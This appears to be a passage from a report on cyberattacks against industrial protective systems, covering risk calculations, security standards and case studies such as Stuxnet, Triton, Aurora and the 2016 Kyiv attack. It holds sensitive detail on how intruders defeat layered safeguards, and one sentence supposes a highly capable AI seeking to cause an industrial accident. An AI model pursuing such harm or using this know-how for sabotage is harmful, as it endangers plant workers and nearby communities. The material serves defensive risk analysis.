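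The inputs are rough. IEC 61511 does not let engineers assume that a control system fails dangerously less often than once every 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, which most companies round to ten. On the Kenexis podcast, Marszal, who has worked on the American version of the standard since 1994, calls this very pessimistic. At that rate, a small plant with 100 control loops would have ten dangerous failures a year. Marszal accepts the figure anyway, partly because staff can usually change a control loop's settings without the formal review that other changes need. A company that wants to assume a lower failure rate has to justify it, and may have to design and maintain the loop as a safety function. The relief valve's figure of one in a hundred may come from a company standard, an outside analysis or just a discussion among the engineers.

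This roughness is tolerable for random faults. Control valves stick often enough for companies to keep records, and a figure that is wrong by a factor of three makes the answer wrong by the same factor. Independence matters much more, because if the alarm and the SIS always failed together, the accident would happen once in 100,000 years instead of once in a million.

### One intruder, several failures

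Youngblood, Blanchard and Diaconeasa (2024), in *Top Event Prevention Analysis Using a Concept of Margin*, use a little algebra to explain what a shared cause does to such a calculation. Let A mean that the alarm response fails and S that the SIS fails. Each can fail for reasons of its own, A₀ and S₀, or because of a common cause, X:

A = A₀ or X

S = S₀ or X

A and S = (A₀ and S₀) or X

Two safeguards can both fail because of two separate faults or because of a single shared cause. Adding more safeguards does not help if the shared cause disables those too. Youngblood and colleagues write about nuclear plants, where the shared cause might be the failure of a power supply that two pumps depend on, or a design error that makes both pumps wear out in the same way. They describe much of the work of risk analysis as a search for such shared causes.

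An intruder who controls the plant's computers can start an accident with a command instead of waiting ten years for the control system to fail. If the intruder also turns off the alarms and makes the screens show normal readings, the operators may not know that anything is wrong. If the intruder controls the SIS as well, only the relief valve is left.

| | Random faults | Intruder who holds the controls, alarms and SIS |
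|---|---|---|
| Starting event | 0.1 per year | Certain |
| Alarm response fails | 0.1 | 1 |
| SIS fails | 0.01 | 1 |
| Relief valve fails | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Accidents | 1 in a million years | 1 in 100 attacks |
| Accidents without a relief valve | 1 in 10,000 years | Every attack |

The right-hand column is a worst case. It assumes that the intruder knows how to overpressure the vessel and that nobody walking past notices a gauge or a shaking pipe. If such an attack happens f times a year, the vessel has about 10⁻⁶ + 0.01f accidents a year. At a rate of one attack in 10,000 years, attacks would cause as many accidents as all the random faults together, and nobody can show from a plant's own history that attacks are rarer than that.

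The one-in-a-hundred chance that a relief valve fails is an average over many valves. A valve that opened one day will almost certainly open the next, so ten attacks on the same vessel in a week do not add up to a one-in-ten chance of an accident. But attacks on a hundred different vessels would on average include one where the valve fails. The figure also applies only if the valve is big enough for the event. At Louisville the relief devices opened and the reactor still burst, so for that runaway reaction their chance of failing to prevent a burst was close to one.

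Wright and colleagues conclude that engineers should give "no or low credit" to any safeguard an attacker could reach through a digital path. Such a safeguard's track record comes from years when nobody was trying to disable it. Wright and colleagues also found that all six analysis methods they reviewed assume that safety controls work and that nobody can alter them.

Youngblood and colleagues doubt that anyone can repair the sum by adding a credible estimate of how often attacks happen. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission left sabotage out of its safety goals because it saw no basis for measuring the risk. A rate taken from past attacks would also go out of date whenever hacking became cheaper, as Ivezic believes it recently has. Youngblood and colleagues would rather measure how difficult an attack is, but in 2024 they still had no working way to do so.

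### What separation is worth

The calculation is less alarming if the intruder controls only some of the layers. On the Kenexis podcast, Marszal argues that attacking the SIS alone generally achieves "a whole lot of nothing", because somebody still has to make the process dangerous. In the example, if an intruder secretly disables the SIS and then waits for the control system to fail by chance, the expected wait for an accident is 10,000 years. Accidents are then a hundred times as frequent as with the SIS working, but still too rare to be useful to an attacker.

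If the intruder takes over the controls and alarms but cannot reach the SIS, both the SIS and the relief valve have to fail, so an attack succeeds one time in 10,000 instead of one in 100. For a vessel with no relief valve, keeping the intruder out of the SIS reduces accidents from one in every attack to one in 100 attacks.

The control system and the SIS are commonly kept physically separate, but Tantawy and colleagues point out that in many plants they exchange data, over the control network or a dedicated cable, because neither can otherwise read the other's sensors. An intruder may attack the SIS directly or take over the control system first and use the connection. The second route can be easier because the SIS treats the control system as trusted. Morella, like Wyman, finds that companies very commonly integrate the two systems.

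Tantawy and colleagues added attacks to the LOPA formula for their overflowing reactor. The ordinary analysis required a safety function that fails no more than once in 113 demands. They then assumed that attackers would compromise the control system once in 100 years. Even with a perfectly secure SIS, the requirement tightened slightly, to one failure in 117, because the attacks created extra emergencies. It tightened to one in 500 when they also assumed a 0.3 percent chance that a direct attack defeats the SIS and a 4 percent chance that an intruder in the control system can reach the SIS from there.

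Better hardware can make up the difference only to a point. Extra sensors and more frequent tests reduce random failures, but according to their formula, if a direct attack had more than about a 1 in 150 chance of defeating the SIS, even a safety function that never broke down by itself would miss the target because of attacks alone.

The attack probabilities are the weak part of this work. Tantawy and colleagues based them on their own security tests and a public database of software flaws, and say that researchers have no agreed data of this kind. Two of their assumptions may also make the plant look safer than it is. They assume that operators would still stop nine out of ten overflows during an attack, and that the control system and the SIS are independent targets if nothing connects them.

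The second assumption fails if some attackers are much better than others. Suppose one intruder in ten can defeat any system in the plant, and the other nine can defeat none. The chance that an intruder can defeat a given system is then 1 in 10. Multiplying gives a 1 in 100 chance that an intruder can defeat two systems, but the true chance is 1 in 10, because anyone who can defeat one can defeat the other. Separate networks still help, since they give defenders more chances to notice a break-in and may put one system out of reach. But a second computerised layer adds less protection against a very capable attacker than multiplying the chances would suggest.

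### When a safety response lets an intruder in

Removing permanent connections between systems still leaves the temporary ones. Staff sometimes need to connect a computer to a controller to check or repair its program, most likely when something has gone wrong. *Safety Graph* (Podder, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Colorado State University, examines what an intruder might gain from such a connection.

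The study used a simulated chemical plant that researchers have long used as a standard test problem. The model included 32 possible faults and the five or six steps that safety procedures prescribe for each, about 190 steps in all. A planning program then searched for any sequence of events that would rupture the reactor.

When the model contained only attacks and equipment faults, the program found a way to disturb the reactor's pressure but no way to rupture the reactor. When the researchers added the safety procedures, the program found a way to rupture it. A pressure sensor appeared to fail, an alarm sounded and the operators recognised the problem. Following the procedure, they then checked the controller's program from a maintenance computer, which had not been on the network until then. The intruder could then use that computer to change the controller's program. If the operators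 skipped the check, the plant recovered normally. Isolating the maintenance computer also blocked the attack, and is the better remedy because the check has a purpose.

A LOPA cannot represent this effect. It gives the alarm response a PFD between zero and one, so the response can lower the calculated risk or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it.

Podder and colleagues tested the computer steps by replaying the sequence on virtual machines linked to the simulated plant, but they used no physical equipment. The program also treated each step as either possible or impossible and did not estimate how likely the sequence was. Its route to a rupture included failures of the relief system's pressure sensor and other protective equipment, which the altered program could cause in the model. A spring-loaded valve does not depend on that program. The result is therefore good evidence that a safety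 procedure can expose a plant's computers, but much weaker evidence that an intruder could burst a real reactor this way. However, the researchers considered only known software flaws, and an attacker who can find new ones might have more routes.

### The security assessment in IEC 61511

The 2003 edition of IEC 61511 dealt with hazards from failing equipment and human error. Morella quotes two clauses on security that the 2016 edition added. The clauses require companies to carry out a security risk assessment to identify the vulnerabilities of the SIS, and to design the SIS to withstand the risks they find.

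On the Kenexis podcast, Marszal explains what the assessment must contain. It must list the devices it covers, the threats to them, and the possible consequences of an attack and their likelihood. It must also consider every phase from design to maintenance, decide whether the plant needs further protection, and record the measures taken. The standard therefore requires an estimate of the likelihood of an attack, which Youngblood and colleagues think nobody can make well.

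For the protection itself, the standard refers companies to another series, IEC 62443, which defines four security levels. Marszal notes in *Managing the Cybersecurity Threat to Hazardous Process Plants* that a SIL is a range of probabilities, while a security level is a list of practices that should stop a certain kind of attacker. Level 1 covers casual or accidental exposure. Level 2 covers attackers with simple means, generic skills and low motivation, and level 3 covers motivated attackers who have moderate resources and know industrial controls. Level 4 covers attackers with the same knowledge and motivation but more resources.

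A highly capable AI that wanted to cause an accident would belong at level 4. McGlone's Kenexis article *How to Quickly Determine if Safety Functions are Vulnerable* calls that level almost impossible to achieve in a plant's control networks at present. The lower levels also assume that attackers with few resources have only generic skills, but AI may undermine that assumption.

### The Security PHA Review

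Marszal and McGlone developed the Security PHA Review partly to avoid guessing how likely an attack is. In a process hazard analysis (PHA), engineers go through a plant section by section and list what could go wrong, along with the causes, consequences and safeguards. US law requires the most hazardous plants to do this analysis and update it every five years, so the review can start from an existing document.

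The reviewers go through the accident scenarios and pick out the hackable ones, in which an intruder could bring about the cause and defeat every safeguard. For each one, they look at the consequence and either set a security level to match it or recommend a safeguard that no intruder can disable. Each section of the plant gets the highest security level that any of its scenarios requires.

Marszal analyses the example of a reactor in which a chemical and hydrogen react over several beds of catalyst. The reaction gives off heat, so the plant feeds in cool hydrogen between the beds. If that flow stops, the next bed gets hotter, the reaction speeds up and releases more heat, and eventually the vessel and its pipes fail. The plant's three safeguards are two alarms that prompt an operator to act and an automatic shutdown in the SIS. All three can be hacked, and so can the valve that supplies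 the cool hydrogen.

In one version of the example, a fire might kill one person, and the reviewers accept security level 2. In another, the reactor releases a toxic cloud that could kill several people outside the plant, which calls for level 4. The reviewers look for a mechanical safeguard instead and find none. A relief valve would not stop the reaction, and a stronger vessel would not help because the temperature has no upper limit. They therefore add an analog mimic of the shutdown, with its own temperature sensor. The scenario then no longer counts as hackable, so the reviewers no longer require level 4.

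The main strength of this method is that its results do not depend on the attacker's skill, because the reviewers assume from the start that the intruder has full control of the computers. A scenario that passes because of a suitable relief valve will still pass when hacking tools improve, whereas a security level that seemed sufficient in 2019 may not be sufficient now.

But the yes-or-no test can pass scenarios that it should not. It works only if the relief valve is big enough, which was not true at Louisville. It also treats operators' mistakes as something an attacker cannot cause, which is questionable. On the Kenexis podcast, Marszal says that nobody can hack an operator putting two bags of an ingredient into a reactor instead of three. But an attacker could change the recipe on the operator's screen, and this report's definition of a cyberattack alone includes deceiving an operator.

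The review also covers only the scenarios identified in the hazard analysis it starts from, so it cannot catch any that the analysis missed. Marszal writes that such a study examines virtually every possible failure. Wright and colleagues are less confident, because the usual method concentrates on single, separate failures. T2 Laboratories had no hazard study to review, and at Louisville the new reactor's designers did not know about the dangerous reaction.

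There appears to be no published figure for the share of accident scenarios that are hackable from beginning to end. Marszal and McGlone say that plants need new unhackable safeguards less often than one might think, which suggests a minority of scenarios but could mean almost any number. Morella comes closest to a count, with results from seven refineries. At one of them, aeSolutions rated two of 23 network zones as high risk, including the process control network, and two as moderate. These figures count zones, each of which may be involved in many scenarios, and the ratings depend partly on estimates of how likely an attack is.

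Companies have a good reason to keep the details secret. Marszal calls a hazard study, in the wrong hands, "an instruction manual for how to blow up your plant", and a list of only the hackable scenarios would be shorter and more useful to an attacker. The percentage of scenarios that are hackable would reveal very little by itself, and any company that has completed the review could calculate it from its own worksheets.

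## Attacks that met protective systems

Hackers have targeted protective equipment at industrial sites at least three times, at a uranium plant in Iran from about 2007, a substation near Kyiv in 2016 and a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia in 2017. A US government laboratory also destroyed one of its own generators in a test. Attacks on two steelworks also appear to have caused damage, though almost nothing is public about their safeguards. No published account of these cases reports a death.

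### The Aurora generator test

In 2006 a team at Idaho National Laboratory was struggling to persuade officials that a cyberattack could break machinery. In the Waterfall Security podcast episode *Failures of Imagination*, team member Aaron Turner recalls a senior army official walking out of a briefing, saying he would call in artillery if he wanted physical destruction. The team eventually got funding for a single attempt to prove it, a Department of Homeland Security project called Aurora. Peterson (2014) reviewed the 840 pages the department later released and found an estimated cost of $2.8 million and a test date of 4 March 2007.

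The team attacked a 27-ton diesel generator connected to a power grid. In North America the grid's voltage rises and falls 60 times a second, and a generator has to keep in step with it. If a circuit breaker connects the two while they are out of step, the grid forces the generator's shaft into step almost instantly. Zeller (2011) reports in *Common Questions and Answers Addressing the Aurora Vulnerability* that the machine took more than a dozen such jolts, some with up to five times the normal twisting force, and that the engine was scrapped. The engineer Joe Weiss lists damage to 14 of the engine's 16 cylinders and a destroyed coupling between engine and generator in Control Global's *18 years later* (2025). The test lasted three minutes and took almost a year to plan, according to Waltman's *Aurora*.

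A protective relay is meant to prevent this by measuring current and voltage and controlling the breaker. Modern relays are small computers, so they can be hacked. One of their functions, the synchronism check, keeps the breaker open unless the voltages on its two sides rise and fall together.

People who know the Aurora test well still disagree about whether the synchronism check was working. Zeller, whose employer makes relays, writes that the testers switched it off as part of the simulated attack, and that the generator lacked other obvious protection, such as vibration switches and an overspeed limit on the engine. Weiss and three others deny in Power Magazine's *What You Need to Know (and Don’t) About the AURORA Vulnerability* that the testers disabled anything. Control Global's *Misconceptions about Aurora* adds that independent consultants had set up the protection to industry standards,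 and that the synchronism check and the vibration sensors were on.

Digital protection failed to save the generator on either account. If Zeller is right, an intruder who reaches a relay can turn its protection off, whereas Weiss's account implies that the intruder would not need to, because the standard protection had a gap. Zeller also accepts that standard generator protection cannot stop a well-executed attack of this kind, partly because relays ignore very brief disturbances to avoid disconnecting generators needlessly.

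The test is much weaker evidence of how hard it would be to reach the relay. The testers owned the equipment, and Zeller complains that they treated several barriers as trivial, including passwords and the alert that a control room would normally receive. In The Langner Group's *Aurora revisited by its original project lead* (2014), Perry Pederson, who directed the government programme, calls the hack itself fairly trivial for someone with an engineering background and access to the substation's equipment. But he says that discovering the weakness took a team of talented engineers a lot of work.

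Turner says the idea came from a Canadian power engineer's story, possibly apocryphal, about a coal-fired plant that blew up when its operators connected it to the grid out of step. Electrical engineers had studied such accidents since at least the 1970s.

The remedy is fairly cheap. Zeller suggests adding a second relay with no communications connections, which a hacker could not reach over a network. *Power Magazine* priced suitable devices at less than a few thousand dollars each, but in 2013 it reported that only two utilities were known to be installing them.

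### Stuxnet and the centrifuges' protection system

The Stuxnet malware attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Press reports attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially confirmed this. The security company Symantec found that an early version was in development by November 2005 and in circulation by November 2007. Outsiders discovered a later version in 2010.

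A gas centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas in a thin tube called a rotor to separate lighter uranium from heavier uranium. Iran's model, the IR-1, turns at about 63,000 revolutions per minute with the gas at near-vacuum pressure. It breaks often. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) cite failure rates of up to 10 percent a year in normal operation in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*

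Iran coped with centrifuge failures by building centrifuges faster than they broke and by adding a digital protection system. According to *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013), the most detailed technical study of the attack, this Cascade Protection System isolated any centrifuge that started to vibrate, so that the others could keep running, and opened exhaust valves if the gas pressure rose too far.

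The early version of Stuxnet took over that system. During an attack, it fed recordings of normal readings to the operators' screens, the alarms and the protection program while the exhaust valves stayed shut and the pressure rose. One intrusion defeated three layers that a safety engineer might have counted separately. Langner found that at the controller level, the attackers used ordinary features rather than unknown software flaws.

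The attackers needed to know the plant extremely well. Langner infers that they tested the malware on a working copy of a set of centrifuges, filled with real uranium hexafluoride. Even so, a small oversight or a change in the plant's layout could have made the attack useless, and Iran later changed the number of centrifuges in each group.

The attackers could have done far more damage than they seem to have wanted. If they had let the pressure keep rising, the gas would have solidified and destroyed hundreds of centrifuges for each infected controller. Instead, the malware monitored the pressure and the condition of the centrifuges, apparently so that it could stop before that happened. Langner concludes that the aim was to wear the rotors out early while making the breakages look like poor engineering. *More on Stuxnet* (Schneier, 2013) quotes Langner's estimate that well over half of the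 development cost went into hiding the attack.

In 2009 the attackers switched to a simpler method. The new version sometimes ran the rotors about a third too fast, and at other times slowed them almost to a standstill and sped them up again. According to Albright and colleagues, it also turned off the warnings and safety controls in the equipment that set the motors' speed. But it did not interfere with the Cascade Protection System, although the attackers already had the code to do so, so the system could still isolate cracked rotors and vent the excess gas. Langner takes this as more evidence that the attackers did not want catastrophic damage.

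Stuxnet's effect is uncertain. In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, more than a tenth of the peak number installed. Albright and colleagues think Stuxnet is a reasonable explanation, but they could not rule out a batch of badly made machines. The plant's output of enriched uranium rose over the same months, though it stayed well below what the centrifuges should have produced. By mid-2010, Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in stock.

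Stuxnet may not count as a purely cyber attack. The early version could not spread by itself, so somebody had to bring it in on a computer or a memory stick. According to SecurityWeek's summary of a 2024 investigation by the newspaper *de Volkskrant*, one source said that an engineer working for Dutch intelligence had installed a water pump carrying the malware at Natanz. He may not have known exactly what he was delivering, but the attackers would still have had a recruit on site, a great advantage over working entirely through networks.

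### Whether springs would have saved the centrifuges

Figures from Langner and from Albright and colleagues allow a rough check of Kenexis's claim that overspeed and overpressure devices could have prevented most of this damage.

An ordinary relief valve would not have stopped the pressure attack. The surrounding air helps the spring hold such a valve shut. At room temperature, uranium hexafluoride turns solid at about 100 millibar, a tenth of atmospheric pressure. On the 10-square-centimetre seat from the earlier example, gas at that pressure pushes outwards with about 10 newtons and the atmosphere pushes back with about 100, so the valve would stay shut even without a spring.

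A mechanical valve could work if it opened into a space under vacuum, such as the dump system that Natanz's digital exhaust valves used. To protect the rotors, though, it would have to respond to a force of well under 10 newtons, compared with 1,000 newtons for the valve at 10 bar. Such a valve may be possible, but it would be special equipment, quite unlike the common relief valve that Kenexis describes.

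Overspeed protection looks more promising. A speed a third above normal increases the outward pull on the trip's weight by nearly 80 percent, which a trip set at 10 percent above normal would easily have detected. The difficulty is fitting one. The published speeds put the wall of an IR-1 rotor about 5 centimetres from its centre, and at 63,000 revolutions per minute (ω ≈ 6,600 radians per second) a weight of just one gram at that distance pulls outwards with

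F = mω²r = 0.001 × 6,600² × 0.05 ≈ 2,200 newtons

This is more than the weight of 200 kilograms, and any imbalance would be dangerous in a rotor that already tends to break. A fixed electrical limit on the motor's power supply, with no processor in it, would probably be more practical than a spring.

Neither device would have helped when the attack slowed the rotors down. An IR-1 vibrates strongly at certain speeds below its normal one, and it can break each time it passes through them. An overspeed trip doesn't react to a machine turning too slowly, and when it does act, it sends the rotor down through the same dangerous speeds. Communications of the ACM describes a research proposal for a "fuse bearing", which gives way before excessive speed or vibration can wreck the equipment and might suit such machines better.

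Gradual wear is also a problem for the Kenexis claim. A mechanical device acts at a fixed limit, which has to be some way above normal conditions. An attacker who wants to shorten a machine's life can keep the stress just below that limit and repeat the attack every month.

As Kenexis says, the overpressure protection at Natanz failed because it was digital. A fixed pressure limit would have ruled out the sudden loss of hundreds of centrifuges, but the attackers were already avoiding that outcome. Nobody knows how much of the damage came from high pressure, high speed or the slowdowns, so the evidence doesn't support the claim that a fixed limit would have prevented most of it.

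### The Kyiv power cut of 2016

On the night of 17 December 2016, hackers opened circuit breakers at a transmission substation outside Kyiv and cut off about a fifth of the electricity the city was using. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* (Cary and Cebul, 2020) attributes the attack to a unit of Russian military intelligence and describes the blackout as lasting several hours, though most accounts give about one. The malware, known as Industroyer or CrashOverride, used information collected during the attackers' first strike on Ukraine's grid a year earlier.

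One component of the malware was meant to disable the substation's protective relays, but it failed. In a 2019 analysis for the security company Dragos, Joe Slowik traced the failure to a mistake in the attackers' code. He argued that the blackout was only the first stage, and that the attackers expected Ukrainian engineers to hurry to restore power by hand. In his view, they wanted the relays disabled when that happened, so that a surge could damage the equipment. Weiss instead believes that the attackers themselves meant to close the breakers out of step, as in the Aurora test.

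Both accounts are interpretations of what the attackers wanted, and under either one, the damage did not happen. Engineers restored the power by hand while the relays were still working. Had the component worked, the result would still have depended on grid conditions at the moment of reconnection. The likely harm would have been wrecked transformers or lines and a much longer blackout, rather than an explosion near people.

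### Triton

The Triton malware came closer than any other publicly known attack to disabling the protection of a plant whose contents could kill people. In 2017 intruders planted it in the safety instrumented system (SIS) of Petro Rabigh, a petrochemical complex in Saudi Arabia. FireEye, a security company that investigated the attack, reported that the intruders had spent almost a year in Petro Rabigh's networks before they reached the computer used to program the SIS. In 2022 the US Justice Department unsealed charges over the attack against an employee of a research institute belonging to Russia's defence ministry.

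The safety controllers had a physical key switch that could block changes to their program. According to the manufacturer, Schneider Electric, staff had left it in the position that allows changes. Attackers could not turn the key remotely, so the switch might well have stopped the attack if somebody on site had set it to block changes.

The malware then shut the plant down by accident. Weiss's *Kinetic cyberattacks damage equipment* (Control Global, 2025) describes two shutdowns, two months apart. Staff took the first for an equipment fault and restarted the plant with the malware still on the programming computer. Investigators found the malware only after the second shutdown.

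Cary and Cebul attribute the shutdown to an error in the attackers' code. Weiss credits the safety controllers, which have three sets of electronics and shut the plant down if they malfunction. These explanations are compatible, since the attackers made a mistake and engineers had designed the controllers so that a fault would end in a safe shutdown. A similar accident may have happened in 2014, when malware that only collected information about industrial networks reportedly triggered an emergency shutdown at another plant.

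Fail-safe design protects against clumsy intruders, but it would have done little against malware that worked as intended. The safety controllers would then have appeared normal while the intruders decided whether to act. The attackers had two more months after the first shutdown to correct their mistake, but failed.

Weiss writes that the attackers meant to blow up the plant by making the process unsafe and then preventing the safety instrumented system (SIS) from responding. He may be right, but no published account describes an attempt to make the process unsafe. Disabling an SIS does no damage by itself, and the attackers might have wanted to keep the ability for a later conflict. If they had tried to blow up the plant, they would still have had to overcome relief valves and other mechanical protection. Investigators have not published an assessment of whether that protection would have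 been sufficient.

### Steelworks in Germany and Iran

In its annual report for 2014, the BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, briefly described an attack on a German steelworks. The intruders used deceptive emails to get into the office network and moved from there to the production network. Control components began to fail, then whole systems. The staff could not shut down a blast furnace in a controlled way, and the plant suffered what the BSI called massive damage.

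The BSI rated the attackers' skills as very advanced and noted that they knew about industrial processes as well as computers. It did not name the plant, the date or the attackers, and no company has publicly identified itself as the victim. The BSI also did not say which safeguards failed or whether the attackers meant to damage the furnace. They may have broken the controls while looking around. That possibility is worrying because it would mean that intruders can wreck heavy equipment without working out how to.

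The problem with the Iranian case, by contrast, is that most of the information comes from the attackers. On 27 June 2022 a group calling itself Predatory Sparrow claimed to have attacked three Iranian steel companies. It published what appeared to be security camera footage from one of them, Khuzestan Steel. In it, workers leave the area, then a machine spills molten steel and a fire breaks out. Israeli media hinted that Israel was responsible, but its government has not said so.

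Khuzestan Steel said it had foiled the attack and prevented damage to its production lines. An Iranian news outlet reported that the plant was idle at the time because of a power cut. If the footage is genuine, the attackers at least caused a fire. It is not publicly known how long they had prepared or which protective systems, if any, they had to get past.

The group said that it had acted carefully to protect innocent people, and the footage is consistent with that. Molten steel is at roughly 1,500°C, and no relief valve or overspeed trip would keep it off a person standing below. If the group had attacked with a full shift beside the machine, the spill might have killed several people, though probably not the 50 or more that would make it a catastrophe.

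### The pipeline explosion in Turkey

Lists of destructive cyberattacks often begin with an explosion on the Baku–Tbilisi–Ceyhan oil pipeline in eastern Turkey on 5 August 2008. The Kurdish militant group PKK claimed responsibility, while Turkish officials blamed a malfunction. More than six years later, Bloomberg cited unnamed sources in reporting that hackers had got in through the pipeline's surveillance cameras, silenced the alarms and raised the pressure until the pipe burst.

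In 2015 the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* challenged that story, citing an internal report it had obtained. According to the report, the cameras that the hackers had supposedly used were installed only after the explosion. This rules out the reported way in but doesn't prove that no hacker was involved. No investigator has published malware, network records or other technical evidence of an attack on the pipeline's controls. A bomb is a simpler explanation, and a group that used bombs had claimed the attack.

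Kenexis calls the cyberattack "alleged". It argues that a relief valve would have helped, but that is true only if excess pressure, rather than explosives, burst the pipe. The case is therefore poor evidence of what hackers can do or what relief valves can prevent.

### Luck, restraint and design

Leaving the pipeline aside, well-resourced teams have repeatedly reached digital protection systems, and some attacks have destroyed equipment. None has caused mass casualties, for reasons that differ by case.

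The best explanation for the limited damage at Natanz is that the attackers held back. They controlled the protection system but chose not to use it for sudden destruction, since a spectacular failure would have exposed them. Even an unrestrained attack would probably have caused a very expensive loss with few casualties, because the gas in a centrifuge is at such low pressure that a crack lets air in rather than gas out. Restraint may have saved lives at Khuzestan Steel, but the attackers are the only source for the claim that they showed any.

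Luck mattered more in Kyiv and Saudi Arabia. In both places the attackers targeted protective equipment, apparently to make physical damage possible, but their own coding mistakes hindered them. Industrial attacks are prone to such mistakes because each plant is different and attackers can rarely rehearse on an exact copy. Cary and Cebul note that past attackers spent as long as seven months studying a target. Better preparation or programming would have reduced the chance of failure.

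Langner argues that future attackers would not need a government's resources, because so much of Stuxnet's cost went into disguising the damage. Triton and the Kyiv attack give some reason to doubt this. The teams behind them did not have to make equipment wear out unnoticed over months, yet they still made errors that ruined their plans. Attackers who skip the disguise spend less, but they still have to understand the plant and write code that works on it.

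Design clearly made a difference in Saudi Arabia, where the safety controllers responded to the attackers' mistake by shutting down the plant. In Kyiv, the blackout was short because operators could run the grid by hand. At Natanz, the later version of Stuxnet left the protection system alone, so it could still limit the losses when rotors broke. All three safeguards worked partly because the attackers had made an error or had held back.

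No relief valve or mechanical overspeed trip stopped the attackers in any of these published cases. The attackers failed before reaching that stage, held back, or attacked equipment that such devices did not protect. The cases are therefore good evidence that digital protection can fail against a skilled team, but they do not show whether mechanical protection would hold.

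## Why few attackers have broken machinery

Attacks like Stuxnet and Triton, which tampered with a plant's protection, are far rarer than attacks that only stop production. The best-documented public count comes from Waterfall Security and ICS STRIVE, a database of industrial cyber incidents. Their *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (Ginter, Hale and Walhof, 2026) counted 57 cyberattacks with physical consequences worldwide in 2025, down from 76 in 2024.

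### What the 57 attacks did

The definition of a physical consequence is broad, covering damage, injuries and deaths but also delays and outages in production or transport. An attack on office computers counts if it stops a factory, even if the attacker never touched the computers that run the machinery. One victim was a Norwegian newspaper that failed to print one day's edition. Another was a Canadian airport where two flights left late after activists took over the loudspeakers.

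No death, injury or wrecked plant equipment appears in any of the 57 entries. The closest case is a container ship that ran aground in the Red Sea because false satellite signals disrupted its navigation. The most expensive attack closed the factories of the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for up to five weeks and cost the British economy an estimated $2.5 billion. It apparently destroyed no machinery, so it falls outside this report's definition of a physical catastrophe.

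Ransomware often stops a plant indirectly. Criminals lock a company's office computers, and managers shut the plant down because they no longer trust its controls. Ginter and colleagues could not determine how many of the 57 attacks in 2025 led to precautionary shutdowns of this kind, because 65 percent of the public reports contained too little detail. In earlier years, roughly 30 percent of cases were precautionary shutdowns, another 30 percent resulted from intrusions into control systems, and another 30 percent resulted from the loss of office systems that production relied on. The rest resulted from trouble at suppliers or customers. If 2025 followed the same pattern, about 17 of the attacks led to precautionary shutdowns and about 17 reached the controls.

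The list contains 24 ransomware attacks, 11 attacks by political activists, three by states and 19 by unknown attackers. Ginter and colleagues think most of the unknown attackers were ransomware gangs too, partly because activists usually boast about their attacks. If so, criminals who wanted money carried out between 60 and 75 percent of the attacks.

That leaves 14 attacks by people who wanted to cause disruption. Many of these attacks targeted computers that industry relies on rather than the machinery itself. For example, Ukrainian activists twice blocked the Russian system that certifies shipments of animal products. In three cases, intruders changed how water or power equipment ran. In one, they opened the gates of a Norwegian dam for four hours, which sent an extra 497 litres per second into a river that can carry 20,000. In the other two, they stopped a small hydroelectric plant in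 Poland and altered the water pressure at a Canadian utility. Few of the 57 attacks therefore seem to have been attempts to wreck a plant.

### Knowing which command does the damage

The usual explanation for why attackers have rarely broken machinery is that they do not understand the plants they break into. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* argues that sending a command to a controller has been easy for years, but predicting what the command will do is much harder.

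An attacker who closes a valve on the heated vessel from the start of this report needs to know what flows through that valve, how quickly the pressure will rise and when the SIS will trip the burner. A chemical engineer can work out some of this from general principles. The rest is specific to the site, including which controller output moves which valve, and the attacker has to get it from drawings and controller programs that may be out of date. The attacker then has to test the plan without using the target plant. Stuxnet's developers seem to have built a working copy of part of the plant to do this. The error in Triton's code went unnoticed until it shut down the real plant.

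This is compatible with Ivezic's point that tens of thousands of engineers have such knowledge, because few people both know process engineering and break into computers. A government can put engineers and hackers on one team, which activists usually cannot do. But even an experienced engineer does not know the wiring of a plant they have never seen.

*APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (2026), a quarterly review by the Russian security company Kaspersky's ICS CERT, calls many current attempts to interfere with industrial equipment "timid, lazy, or clumsy". Help Net Security counts about 40 incidents in the review and says that only a handful reached machinery.

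One of them was at a food plant in Israel. According to Cooling Post's *Cyber attacker targets refrigeration plant*, the company called in refrigeration engineers in May when temperatures rose. An intruder had reprogrammed the controllers of the carbon dioxide cooling system, which sent liquid into compressors built for gas. Liquid hardly compresses, so it destroyed the compressors, and carbon dioxide escaped into the air. The replacements did not match the originals, and engineers spent most of a week reworking the system to fit them. Profero, the security company that investigated, attributes the attack to Cyber Isnaad Front, a group that it says the Iranian state directs.

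In another case, the same group changed a refrigeration system's alarm and protection limits along with its normal settings. Staff noticed in time to save the products. At both sites, much as at Natanz, the intruder could reach the digital protection, so it did little to stop the attack. Kaspersky ICS CERT mentions no injuries, but carbon dioxide can suffocate people in an enclosed space, so a larger release near workers could have been dangerous.

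ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water treatment and desalination plants, is much cruder. The security company Darktrace analysed it. The program first checks whether it is running at a water plant in Israel, but a mistake makes this check fail even at its intended targets, and the program deletes itself. Correcting the mistake would not have been enough to make the attack work, because the function meant to raise chlorine levels only adds a block of text to a file, and the code meant to communicate with controllers is unfinished. Only the part that copies the malware to USB sticks works.

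Researchers disagree about how seriously to take the ZionSiphon malware. Darktrace warned that it could do significant damage if activated. DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report* suggests that it may be partly propaganda, since it cannot affect any equipment and contains messages about attacking Israeli cities. DomainTools' reading fits the code better. Darktrace's warning makes sense for a finished version, but physical limits such as the size of a plant's dosing pumps would still restrict the damage.

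The developers of fast16 knew far more about their target. Researchers at SentinelLabs traced this sabotage tool to 2005, five years before outsiders discovered Stuxnet. It spread through Windows networks and altered the results of programs that engineers use to simulate physical processes. According to Symantec, it lowered the calculated pressures only in simulations of explosions and compression, and only once the simulated material became as dense as uranium or plutonium does in a nuclear weapon. The engineers would have seen plausible results and no sign of tampering. The developers kept adding support for other versions of the simulation software, which suggests that somebody used the tool, but its effect is unknown.

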